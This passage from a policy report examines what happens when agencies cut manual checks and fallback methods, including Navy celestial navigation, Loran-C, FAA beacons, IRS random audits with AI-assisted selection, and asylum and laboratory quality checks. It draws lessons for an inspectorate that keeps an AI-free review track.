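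The Navy had a sensible reason for the cuts, since officers needed time to learn its new electronic charting system. Its head of training said in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* that "we don't have infinite training time available." But the Navy dropped the inspections and exam questions before it dropped the courses. By the time the Academy's superintendent asked ships' commanders about cutting the course, their crews already had less reason to practise, which may have made the skill seem less useful than it was.

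Rogers told AP that the Navy had not taught celestial navigation for about ten years, so new lieutenants had never learned it. The gap was about 15 years for officers from the university units. Rogers had studied the subject for two weeks in 2004, before joining a cruiser on which he never needed a sextant.

The Academy had kept its sextants but needed help to rebuild the teaching. Timothy Tisch, an instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy in Kings Point, New York, shared his materials. His academy trains officers for commercial shipping and had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. A retired Navy captain had seen the danger in the early 1980s and set up a foundation to stay in touch with people who could teach the subject. It grew to more than 500 navigators but closed in 2002 because, he said, the old navigators had all died.

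### What came back

The Academy's three hours of celestial navigation consisted of slides, homework and tests. Midshipmen learned the theory but not how to use a sextant, a spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year also had some exposure to celestial navigation on summer cruises, according to Arneson. Even so, nobody expected them to navigate by the stars afterwards. The Navy's school for surface officers in Newport, Rhode Island, taught the subject for 26 hours, including sextant practice. A commercial course in 2026, the Maritime Institute's *Celestial Navigation (Operational Level)*, lasts nearly three weeks and costs $3,500.

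The best evidence that the fleet can still navigate without GPS comes from the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship. In February 2022, its crew sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California in five days without electronic navigation. O'Donnell, an instructor from Newport, and Chlaupek, the ship's navigator, led the attempt. The ship was 5 nautical miles off course after the first day but stayed within 2 nautical miles of its course for the rest of the voyage. By the time the ship reached San Diego, the crew's plotted positions were within 1 nautical mile of the planned track.

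Both leaders spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the calculations took three to four hours a day. The crew routinely went 12 hours overnight without a new position, and clouds twice stretched the gap beyond 15 hours. They had practised on two earlier ocean crossings, with GPS available for comparison, so an ordinary crew that lost GPS without warning would probably do worse. The test was also not perfectly blind, because regulations required the quartermasters, who kept one of the two paper plots, to log the ship's GPS coordinates.

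Elsewhere in the fleet, practice has lagged behind the rules. Since 2015 the Navy has required every ship to do a set of celestial observations and calculations daily. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the navigators' course whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that it was the first task they dropped when paperwork piled up. The poll was informal, and O'Donnell is an advocate of celestial navigation. But the students were training to be navigators or assistant navigators, so other officers had probably practised even less.

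The Coast Guard had a similar problem. It required its largest ships to maintain proficiency in celestial navigation, but a 2017 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute observed that most sextants were checked for property inventories more often than officers on watch used them.

The Navy has since put more effort into the subject. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the Newport course grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and that the commander of the surface fleet has ordered ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings. DVIDS's *Surface Warfare Engineering School Command (SWESC) Great Lakes Trains Navy Quartermasters* (2026) reports that new quartermasters were learning it at Great Lakes, Illinois, in April 2026. The department says the longer Newport course raised graduation and pass rates among enlisted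 students by 17%. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of whether crews keep practising at sea, and many ships ignored an earlier order.

### A radio network that closed

Loran-C was a chain of powerful ground stations that sent precisely timed radio pulses. A receiver worked out its position from the differences in their arrival times. The signals were much stronger than those from satellites, so they were harder to jam. A government evaluation, quoted by the FAA (2014), had found that a modernised version could meet aviation, harbour and timing requirements and reduce the effects of a GPS disruption.

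The United States closed its Loran-C network even though it had spent $160 million over ten years on partly modernising the stations, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*. Closing them would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years, according to the budget estimate in Inside GNSS's *FY 2010 Budget Outline Proposes to End Loran*. The Department of Homeland Security certified that the country didn't need Loran-C as a backup for GPS, although the government had not yet decided whether GPS needed a backup. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) scheduled the shutdown to start around 8 February 2010 and finish by 1 October.

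Five years later, two deputy secretaries wrote to Congress that the administration was working on a timing network based on eLoran, the modernised version of Loran, as a first step towards a full backup, according to *US to Build eLoran Timing, then Navigation Network to Complement GPS Timing* (2015), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for a GPS backup. The Transportation Department then tested several technologies and published the results in January 2021 in *Complementary PNT and GPS Backup Technologies Demonstration Report* (Hansen, Mackey and colleagues, 2021). In April 2025 Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, urged the department to hurry, writing that eLoran would need government radio spectrum but no government money to build. A House subcommittee was still examining the options in June 2026, according to Inside GNSS's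 *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026).

In December 2026, nearly 17 years after the shutdown began, RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) still called for a national ground-based backup. In RNTF's *Decades-old budget lies still harming National Security* (2026), three retired senior officials blame misleading budget claims in the 2000s. The country has so far saved the money and avoided the disaster that campaigners fear, as supporters of the closure can point out, but a backup that takes more than 17 years to replace will not be ready when someone needs it.

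China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia kept their Loran systems running, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). Britain closed its eLoran service but kept one transmitter, which can provide the time but not a position. In 2025 the British government announced £71 million for a national eLoran programme. RNTF's *UK MOD moving on eLoran* (2026) reports that the defence ministry has also ordered a version it can move around the world.

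### A beacon network that shrank

The FAA chose to shrink its fallback network of VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range) beacons instead of closing it. The beacons show pilots their direction from a known point on the ground. According to Flying magazine, there were once nearly 1,000 of them, more than 95% were past their economic life, and replacing them all would have cost $1 billion.

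Under a policy published in 2016, the FAA planned to shut about 300 navigation beacons and keep 594. It would extend the remaining beacons' approved range from 40 to 70 nautical miles at 5,000 feet, so that each covered about three times the area. A pilot who lost GPS could then fly from beacon to beacon, or land without satellite guidance at an airport within 100 nautical miles. The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) tells pilots to keep practising beacon approaches without loading them into their GPS.

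This was a better plan than closing everything, because the agency first decided what the fallback had to achieve. But the programme did not pay to keep the remaining beacons working. Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, reports that most are more than 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable". The agency has no contract for buying new ones, cannot afford to develop a full replacement, and lists taking parts from other beacons as one option.

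A shortage of funds also ended the reduction programme early, in July 2026. By April the FAA had shut 215 beacons, so it will keep more than it planned, about 700. Coverage still has gaps, and many beacons are out of service. FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to a charting meeting, concludes that pilots cannot be expected to work out the gaps for themselves and asks the agency to shade them on its charts. (Airliners will have a separate backup based on distance-measuring beacons, which the FAA plans to extend until 2035.)

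The need for such backups is growing, though mostly outside the United States so far. Researchers at Georgia Tech identified 22 hot spots of interference with ships' GPS, and airliners regularly receive false signals near war zones and in northern Europe, according to RNTF. *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026) describes how university researchers traced powerful interference to satellites.

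American pilots lost some satellite guidance in January 2026, when a disturbance in the upper atmosphere disrupted the service that corrects GPS for landings. Lawrence reports that aircraft across the mainland and Alaska lost the service's precision approaches between 19 and 21 January, though less precise guidance still worked. The country had 4,985 published approaches that used this service and 1,290 that used the basic type of ground-based landing system. The ground system could therefore provide a fallback at some airports, but not everywhere pilots had come to rely on satellites.

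### What an inspectorate would lose

If the inspectorate stopped training recruits to work without AI, it would immediately start saving about 1,650 hours a year. After ten years, its staff would have turned over and nobody would be left to teach the skill. Even with teachers, training all 50 reviewers would take the 16,500 hours the office had saved, which is more than ten full-time staff work in a year.

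The Navy could borrow from Kings Point because that academy had kept teaching navigation without GPS. If every inspectorate adopts AI at about the same time, there may be none that still teaches review without AI. The experienced reviewers who train the first recruits should therefore also prepare some of them to teach. The director could share teachers with other offices, but should check each year that those offices still have teachers to share.

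A three-hour introduction would not give the director a fallback, because a recruit needs five times as long for one supervised case and she plans 30 of them. Requiring everyone to practise would not be enough either if managers let paperwork come first. O'Donnell and Chlaupek suggest that navigators submit their daily celestial checklist with the ship's noon report. Similarly, the director could add the number of unaided cases each team completes to the monthly figures that managers already read.

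The inspectorate's separate file server and AI-free computers will age, as the beacons did, and a plan that covers only their purchase will leave the next director with machines that nobody can repair. The current director should budget for replacements from the start and tell reviewers which records they cannot reach through the backup.

An inspectorate rebuilding unaided review would find it harder to check its progress than a crew relearning celestial navigation. A ship has one correct position, and the Essex's crew could compare their results with GPS. As a safety check, a team elsewhere on the ship watched the GPS display and would warn the navigator if the ship strayed more than 10 nautical miles from its track. An inspectorate has no comparable reference for the breaches its reviewers have missed, so it needs planted cases and later events to find out whether the skill has returned.

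Celestial navigation also goes out of date slowly, because the stars move predictably. A sextant stored for 17 years still works with a current almanac. Laws, industries and firms' records change much faster, so a reviewer relying on a ten-year-old manual might look for the wrong breaches in files that no longer exist.

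## What happened to the US tax agency's random audits

Unlike the Navy, which dropped its manual method, the IRS kept the National Research Program, its random audits of tax returns. But it cut the sample by more than two-thirds and then used AI to help choose the returns. The main figure based on these audits is the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time.

### A shrinking sample

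The IRS had earlier measured taxpayer compliance through the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. Its examiners checked returns line by line, which was slow for the agency and a burden on taxpayers. The IRS cancelled the programme in the 1990s. The National Research Program, launched in 2001, produced the first study of taxpayer compliance since 1988, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program provides tax gap measure*. In the meantime, the agency had only ageing evidence on how much people cheated.

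The table shows the new programme's sample sizes, from *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A tax year is the year people earned the income, so the audits come later.

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample |
| 2006 | 12,800 | The IRS began combining three years of audits in each estimate |
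| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year | No major changes |
| 2015 | 14,200 | More data on a health insurance credit |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | New minimum size, with fewer examiners available |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half chosen the old way, half with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI-assisted selection only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI-assisted selection only |

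The 2006 reduction was milder than it looks, because three years of audits still added up to about 38,000 returns. The 2016 cut did far more damage. Federal agencies must estimate their improper payments, meaning money paid to the wrong people or in the wrong amounts. To save money while it redesigned the programme, the IRS audited only the returns it needed for those estimates, and all of those returns claimed certain tax credits. The 2016 sample therefore provides little information about other taxpayers, such as a business owner who claimed none of those credits.

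The IRS described the cut as temporary, but the sample has not recovered, and officials told GAO they expected it to stay at 4,000. With the same design, a sample of 4,000 has a margin of error almost 90% wider than one of 14,200. The loss of precision is greater for some groups. The programme used to audit more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, and now audits fewer than 500.

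The larger samples had shown that people misreport about 1% of their income when employers withhold tax and report wages to the IRS, but about 55% when nobody else reports the income. Sole proprietors, such as self-employed plumbers, accounted for more of the tax gap than any other group of individuals. Yet when Congress gave the IRS tens of billions of dollars in 2022, partly for enforcement, the agency's spending plan included no initiative aimed at them.

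### How AI came to choose the returns

Under the old method, the IRS grouped returns by characteristics such as reported income, self-employment and credits claimed, then drew a random sample from each group. The new method starts with the same broad groups. AI models then score each return for its risk of noncompliance and for how much an audit might change the tax owed, and the IRS draws two samples.

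AI Sample 1 contains 1,500 returns a year. The IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about kinds of noncompliance that are new or that recent random audits have seldom covered. It then draws at random from every group, so every return has a chance of selection and the sample remains a probability sample.

The IRS selects the 2,500 returns in AI Sample 2 from the remainder because auditing them seems likely to change the tax substantially. These audits can help train the models and bring in revenue, but they cannot alone be used to measure cheating among taxpayers the models rate as low-risk. The number of audits designed to represent all individual taxpayers has therefore fallen by nearly 90%, from 14,200 to 1,500 a year.

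Since the 2020 tax year, no part of the programme has been an AI-free track, because AI helps to select every case. The random final draw keeps Sample 1's estimates unbiased, but the redesign also included a plan to automate the choice of which issues examiners look at on each return. That could do more harm to the sample's value as a benchmark, because examiners may never look at a kind of cheating that the software overlooks. GAO did not assess this planned change.

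The IRS had a good opportunity to compare the two methods in 2019, when it selected 4,000 returns with each. It dropped the old method after that year, even though it did not expect complete audit results until late 2024 or soon after. Officials told GAO that early data showed the new process working as intended. They were also keeping the ability to restore the old process until they had evaluated the pilot, but had no plans to do so.

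They intended to compare how often audits led to no change in tax, and how large the changes were. Sample 2 should do well on both measures because the models select its returns for that purpose, but a sample that represents the whole population has to include many honest taxpayers. A better test would check whether Sample 1 and the 4,000 traditional audits give similar estimates of underreporting for 2019, and how precise each estimate is.

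GAO also found that no set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models. The IRS replied that junior analysts had already reproduced the risk models from its documents, and it has since filled most of the gaps. The IRS has made slower progress on the comparison. GAO's follow-up entries show that the IRS wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024 but had not finished documenting one part of it. Work on a process to validate the models was on hold in May 2025 because of competing priorities.

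### The case for fewer random audits

The IRS had good reasons to look for savings. Congress cut the agency's budget by 23% after inflation between 2010 and 2021, and a seven-year hiring freeze kept it from replacing staff who left, according to *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (Holtzblatt, 2026). Over roughly the same period, the share of individual returns it audited fell from 1% to 0.3%, which made each random audit harder to justify.

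Officials wanted the redesign to drop cases that, according to past data, had little influence on the formulas for selecting ordinary audits. They also wanted to give experienced examiners returns that made better use of their skills. They expected to learn more about high-income taxpayers and new forms of cheating. They hoped to combine random audits with ordinary ones, after statistical adjustment, and to update their estimates more often. The estimate for 2014–2016 had appeared only in October 2022.

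These arguments are strong if the main aim is to improve the selection of ordinary audits, but weaker if it is to measure the tax gap, because samples weighted towards risky returns gave widely varying estimates in Henderson and colleagues' test. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the overall estimate less certain. Ordinary audits can only partly make up for the smaller samples, because the IRS mostly doesn't choose those returns at random.

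### What the examiners missed

Even a large random sample shows only what examiners find. The IRS adjusts for this with detection-controlled estimation, a statistical method that uses differences between examiners to estimate how much they missed.

Suppose three examiners each audit 20 similar returns from self-employed people. They find an average of $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000 of unreported income per return, or $180,000 in total. If the returns really are alike, the differences come from the examiners. If all three had matched the best one, they would have found $300,000, so the estimate rises by two-thirds. The IRS makes this kind of adjustment for individual lines or groups of lines on the tax return, using a hypothetical "best" examiner as the standard and controlling for other factors. The method generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type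 of income.

For 2014–2016, the correction raised the estimate of tax lost through individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The agency thus estimated that its examiners had found only about half of the lost tax. The correction varied greatly by type of income or credit, as these GAO figures show.

| Source of underreporting | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
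| Sole proprietors' income | $34 billion | $80 billion |
| Income from partnerships, S-corporations, estates and trusts | $6 billion | $25 billion |
| Capital gains | $4 billion | $18 billion |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | $24 billion | $28 billion |
| Child tax credits | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| All individual underreporting | $145 billion | $278 billion |

Before the correction, errors in the Earned Income Tax Credit seem to cost about 70% as much as sole proprietors' underreporting, but after it they cost 35% as much. An agency that treated its examiners' findings as the truth could spend too much time on low-paid workers' credits and too little on business income. It could also underrate an AI model by counting a correct warning as a false alarm when the examiner had missed the violation.

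The corrected figure can also be wrong. If every examiner, including the best one, misses a certain scheme, the estimate will be too low. If some examiners report violations that did not happen, the method may raise the others' results to match, making the estimate too high. IRS officials told GAO they didn't know which error was larger. They also said they could not easily test the method in the field, because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

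In something close to a double review, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the programme's usual examiners independently marked which issues deserved an audit on the same returns, filed by people with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally picked different issues. If the usual examiners consistently overlook the issues the specialists picked, the correction will not include those issues.

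Smaller samples also make the correction harder because fewer examiners will audit 15 returns with the same type of income. GAO also found that officials in the division whose examiners do these audits were unfamiliar with the method, so nobody was using it to improve the examiners' training. In July 2025, the IRS said it was working with an outside group on a new method and planned to use it in a tax gap report due in summer 2026.

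### AI in ordinary audits

The IRS also uses AI to help select ordinary audits and the issues to examine in them. In May 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that the agency lacked sufficient processes to tell whether its AI models worked better than the methods they replaced. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) covers three projects.

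One model reads individual returns that an older scoring formula has already selected and suggests the three issues most worth examining. The examiner can drop them or add others. People used to do this screening, but different employees reached different results on the same returns. Before adopting the model, the IRS compared it with manual screening in a controlled pilot. Automation then let the agency move 14 screeners to audit work, which it estimated could add $26.1 million a year in tax assessments. That figure is the expected value of the extra audits, not a measure of whether the model chooses issues better than the screeners did.

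For companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, the IRS uses a model to find unusual entries. The agency tested the model on past audits but ran no randomised trial, and it had no specific data on the results of audits the model helped select. The third model is used to find risks in very large partnerships. By April 2024 the IRS had chosen to audit 82 of the partnerships this model flagged, but none of those audits had closed in time for TIGTA's review. The agency was also checking a sample of partnerships that the model had classified as free of risk, which could reveal some of the risks it misses.

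The IRS had tested all three models before using them, but TIGTA found that it had no adequate ongoing comparison to show whether they improved audits. TIGTA recommended feeding the results of completed audits back into the models. This would help the IRS notice suggestions that repeatedly prove unproductive, but it would still need random audits to find what the models overlook. The older scoring formula, which the IRS introduced in 1969 and still uses, also depends on data from the National Research Program.

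The agency agreed to monitor the models' performance, subject to staffing constraints and new Treasury guidance on AI.

### Fewer staff and more AI

Those constraints were already severe. Holtzblatt reports that one in four revenue agents, the examiners who handle more complex audits, left between January and May 2025, and that the whole agency had lost 19% of its staff by October. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) puts the 2025 cuts at more than a quarter of the workforce and reports that headcount remained mostly unchanged in 2026 despite more than 4,000 hires. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the total is consistent with historical levels, but that the inspector general found many experienced employees had left.

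TIGTA (2025) reported in October that Treasury leaders expect AI to help make up for the cuts. But the cuts also reduced the staff who build and check the AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research unit, which produces the tax gap estimates, lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. The IRS's list of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, partly because it added older projects. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency had hundreds of AI uses by September 2026 and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

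Officials also told GAO that fewer audits would mean less data for training models or updating them when tax law changes. One official said the agency might not use a model for prioritising audits because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. AI cannot simply replace IRS examiners, because the models depend partly on what examiners find.

Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion in the 2024 financial year to $6.5 billion in 2025, while enforcement and collection staff fell by 27%, according to Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*. The drop looks unusually steep because audit revenue had risen by 41% in 2024. The 2025 figure is about 8% below the implied 2023 level. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, told lawmakers that the IRS was using technology to target audits more efficiently.

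Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell* that total tax receipts reached a record $5.3 trillion in the same year, 13.2% more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation. Neither total receipts nor audit revenue shows whether people are cheating more, because receipts grow with wages and prices, and audit revenue can fall just because examiners do fewer audits. A large enough and recent random sample could separate these effects.

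### Where the programme stands

The National Research Program still exists. In August 2025 the IRS completed a memo on its yearly sampling method, including changes to the models to reflect new tax law. But GAO's published sample sizes stop at the 2021 tax year, so they do not show how many random audits the agency has done since the staff cuts.

The latest tax gap projection, published in October 2024, put the gap at $696 billion for 2022. It still relied on individual audits from 2014–2016, adjusted for later returns. According to Barry Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025 but still listed it as delayed after congressional hearings in spring 2026. Bisignano had questioned the usefulness of the estimates and said he was reviewing how much of the gap the agency could address. Johnson, who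 says he set up the IRS research programme now in use, accepts that such a review may be worthwhile but argues that it should not delay the regular estimates. In September 2026, Michigan Public was still citing the $696 billion estimate.

A new tax break shows why the delay can matter. For 2025, workers could deduct part of their overtime pay, and employers did not have to report the qualifying amount. By 14 April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed the deduction, probably about a fifth of those who had filed. The Tax Policy Center, where Holtzblatt works, had estimated that 9% of tax units (roughly, households) would benefit. She says differences in definition probably do not explain a gap that large, which raises concerns about mistakes and false claims.

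Even 1,500 returns drawn entirely at random would probably include more than 200 of these claims, enough for a rough estimate of how many are wrong. But Holtzblatt expects Congress to have no reliable data on compliance before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

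## Protecting the track when budgets are cut

The IRS cut its random audits when money and examiners ran short, and the director of the inspectorate should expect pressure to do the same. The office gives up 480 AI-assisted reviews a year to maintain her hold-out of 320 cases, and it benefits only if the AI goes wrong and the hold-out reveals the problem. Suppose a bad update arrives on average once every six years and the hold-out has a two-in-three chance of revealing it. A director who serves four years would then have a 62% chance of leaving before the hold-out reveals one.

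Agencies also often buy AI in the hope of needing fewer people. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* describes Elon Musk's claim that AI could painlessly automate a huge proportion of the US federal workforce. Federal News Network's *AI reprices public-sector knowledge work*, a commentary by the head of an AI consultancy, expects a slower change, in which agencies delay filling vacancies because the same team gets more done. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that Department of Veterans Affairs officials deny any such plan, and that a lawmaker said some employees report incorrect information from the claims technology. If a finance ministry paid for the inspectorate's AI because it cut the time per case from 10 hours to 4, every case handled without AI will look like a missed saving.

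### When duplication is worth paying for

The classic defence of duplication in government is Martin Landau's 1969 paper "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Landau disagreed with the many administrators who thought an ideal organisation had no overlap. He argued that nobody could detect the errors of an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). He also drew on John von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can form a reliable system, and said that "only arithmetic increases in redundancy" are needed for geometric increases in reliability (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). For example, if three independent reviewers each miss 10% of breaches, only 0.1% get past all three.

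Landau's arithmetic underestimates how many breaches two reviewers will miss if they make the same mistakes, or if they take less care because someone else will check. Suppose each reviewer relies on the other and misses 35% of breaches instead of 10%. Even if their errors are independent, about 12% of breaches will get past both of them, more than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

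Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled this problem with game theory, using agencies that choose their own policies or effort. He found that several agencies can do worse than one because of collective action problems. Redundancy can help when the agencies want something different from the politician in charge, but it helps less if even one of them largely shares her aims. Redundancy may be unnecessary if she can take the job away from an agency. The director can threaten to end her AI supplier's contract, but the threat is of little use if she cannot tell when the AI is getting worse. A hold-out helps her find out, and its reviewers have no second reviewer to rely on.

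Some duplication is wasteful. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that contractors in China's public-private partnerships faced higher compliance costs where there was more bureaucratic redundancy. The inspectorate's second reviewer works from a file the firm has already submitted, so the office bears most of the cost. The second review still wastes money if both reviewers read the same AI summary, or if nobody would act on a disagreement. A manager may well be right to want to abolish a second signature on AI-drafted findings.

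### What recent cuts did to checks

In Britain, the Home Office has been under pressure to clear a backlog of asylum claims. The number awaiting a first decision fell by 40% between the end of 2023 and October 2025, to about 58,500. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that managers had put output ahead of quality. The department had lowered its target for routine quality checks from 3.5% of decisions to 2%, and added a check of 2% of interviews.

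The table shows what happened to the checks on decisions. The last two periods overlap by five months.

| | April 2023–March 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | November 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the routine sample | 998 | 3,069 | 3,040 |
| Share rated satisfactory (target 75%) | 45% | 51% | 54% |
| Second-level checks | Not published | 502 | 258 |

The routine sample tripled after the first year, so the lower target still meant at least as many checks as at the height of the backlog drive. The decline was clearer in second-level checks, in which senior caseworkers assess the specialists who score the decisions. Some units had stopped doing them or never started. Similar checks on interviews rose from 87 to 133, but this offset only a small part of the fall.

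The specialists' scores may need that scrutiny. In the routine sample for the year to October 2025, 6% of decisions received the lowest score, which mostly means the outcome was probably wrong. But when a central team checked 47 decisions to grant asylum in August and September 2025, it found that 37 lacked enough evidence and were likely to be incorrect. This was one small check, and the cases may have been unusual.

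Quality is lower than in 2019 and 2020, when the department met its target in some quarters. The effect of weaker checking is much harder to judge, because the department also hired people without the necessary skills and shortened their training. New appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24, but Tuckett did not investigate whether poor decisions caused the increase. The Home Office had said in its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) that it sped up processing "whilst maintaining the integrity of the system."

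In the United States, staff cuts in 2025 stopped some checks. The FDA sends food laboratories samples whose contents it knows and compares their results, much as an inspectorate might use planted cases. Douglas (2025) reported for Reuters that in April 2025 the FDA suspended these tests for a network of about 170 laboratories until at least the end of September. According to an internal email, the reason was the loss of staff, including a quality assurance officer, a chemist and two microbiologists. The suspended tests included one planned for a parasite in spinach.

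Days later the FDA also suspended its tests for milk laboratories. Polzin explains in *Suspension of FDA’s Grade “A” Milk Proficiency Testing Program* that the national milk code requires every certified analyst to take one each year. The laboratories had already tested that year's samples, but the FDA no longer had the staff to analyse the results. According to Dairy Herd Management's *U.S. FDA Suspends Milk Quality Tests Amid Workforce Cuts*, the health department gave a different explanation, saying that the FDA's laboratory had been due to close anyway and that testing would pause during the move to a new one.

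The loss of the tests is documented, but the warnings that laboratories would miss contamination were predictions. Routine testing of milk continued. Polzin cites a review which found that laboratories' results improved between 2012 and 2018 while they took part in FDA tests. This suggests that the tests were useful, but it does not show how quickly accuracy would fall without them.

Social Security, the US pension and disability agency, has cut 8,000 jobs, or 14% of its workforce, since January 2025, according to *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025* (Bramwell, 2026). Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the agency was reassigning hundreds more employees to improve its telephone service. The agency also reviews many disability awards before it pays them. Its figures on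 these reviews for the 2024 financial year predate the cuts, so any claim that the cuts have damaged the reviews is still a prediction.

### Does a legal duty keep a manual method alive?

The table compares the five precedents from tax, elections, aviation and navigation.

| Method | Legal duty or guidance | Who pays | Who outside uses the results | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tax audits | Duty to estimate improper payments; otherwise agency policy | IRS | Congress, auditors and researchers | 4,000 audits a year instead of 14,200, with AI helping to choose them all |
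| Ballot audits | Law in seven states | States and counties | Candidates, parties and voters | Routine audits in Colorado since 2017, larger ones in Georgia |
| Manual flying | Law for simulator training, guidance for ordinary flights | Airlines | Regulators, for simulator training | Simulator training; practice on ordinary flights varies |
| Celestial navigation | Navy orders | Navy | Nobody | Dropped by 2006, revived from 2011, practised unevenly |
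| Ground beacons | Published agency policy | FAA | Pilots use the signals | About 700 of nearly 1,000, most over 30 years old |

The methods that the law specifically requires have lasted best, but the requirement seems to protect only the part it covers, such as pilots' simulator training or the audits behind the IRS's estimates of improper payments. The Navy's orders were binding too, but crews on many ships ignored them when nobody checked.

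Five chosen cases are weak evidence that a legal duty protects a method. If two of the five methods had a strong legal duty and two survived well, they would be the same two one time in ten by chance alone. The cases are also not a random sample, since methods that disappeared without a dispute leave few records. Audits may also survive for reasons other than the law. States that pass audit laws probably valued audits already, and losing candidates have a strong reason to demand them.

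Social Security is a better test, because different legal rules apply to similar reviews within one agency. State offices decide who qualifies for disability benefits, and federal staff review some of the favourable decisions. The table's figures come from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. The savings are the lifetime benefits that the government will not have to pay, divided by the number of reviews. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is for people with low incomes.

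| Decision | Legal requirement | Share reviewed in 2024 | Average saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disability insurance award | At least 50% | 51.1% | $3,300 |
| New award, SSI only | At least 50% | 51.8% | $380 |
| Continued disability insurance award | Enough to ensure high accuracy | 2.5% | $1,100 |
| Continued award, SSI only | None | 0% | None |

The agency reviewed new SSI awards about 20 times as often as continued insurance awards, although each SSI review saved about a third as much on average. Further reviews of continued awards might save less than past ones, but the percentage set in the law is still the most likely explanation for the difference.

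### How protections fail

A legal minimum can therefore work, but an office can meet it in ways that defeat its purpose. The Social Security Administration picks cases for its 50% reviews from the decisions that a predictive model rates as most likely to be wrong, according to its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026). This saves more money than a random draw would, but the results cannot show how often ordinary decisions are wrong, so the agency needs separate reviews to measure that.

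An office can also meet a quota by spending less time on each case. During an earlier hiring freeze, the federal employees' union AFGE said that Social Security's review office had shrunk from about 1,400 people to perhaps 1,000. Managers in Dallas were raising each reviewer's load from 8 new disability cases a day to 10. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time for each case from 60 minutes to 48. The union has an interest in presenting staffing as inadequate, but any office with a fixed quota and fewer people has less time for each case.

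Governments can change the minimum too. A 1999 federal rule on checking food stamp payments, published in the Federal Register as *Food stamp program*, amended the minimum sample sizes for states and had "workload reduction" in its full title. The inspectorate's rule should set a number of cases rather than a percentage, because precision depends mainly on the number. It should also require staff to draw the cases at random from the whole caseload and review the original files without AI.

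A separate budget line makes it harder for managers to spend the track's hours on the backlog. But it also shows a finance ministry exactly how much closing the track would save, as the budget estimate did for the Loran-C radio network. A separate line is most useful for spending that managers can easily put off, such as replacing the AI-free computers. The unaided cases are probably safer in the ordinary casework budget, since the office has to review those firms anyway. Money alone will not keep a small team together, and the FDA's tests show how much can depend on a few specialists.

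Publishing the results lets outsiders see a decline but does not force anyone to reverse it. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* recommended that the Home Office improve its quality checks, and Tuckett found many of the same problems two years later. The two sides also disagreed on the current share of satisfactory decisions, which inspectors calculated as 54% and the Home Office put at 62%.

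The Home Office has also proposed new labels for its published results, under which many decisions it now rates unsatisfactory would become "correct decisions with errors". Based on the inspectors' figures, it could then describe 94% of its decisions as correct in some sense. To prevent this, an office should fix its definitions in advance and publish the raw counts.

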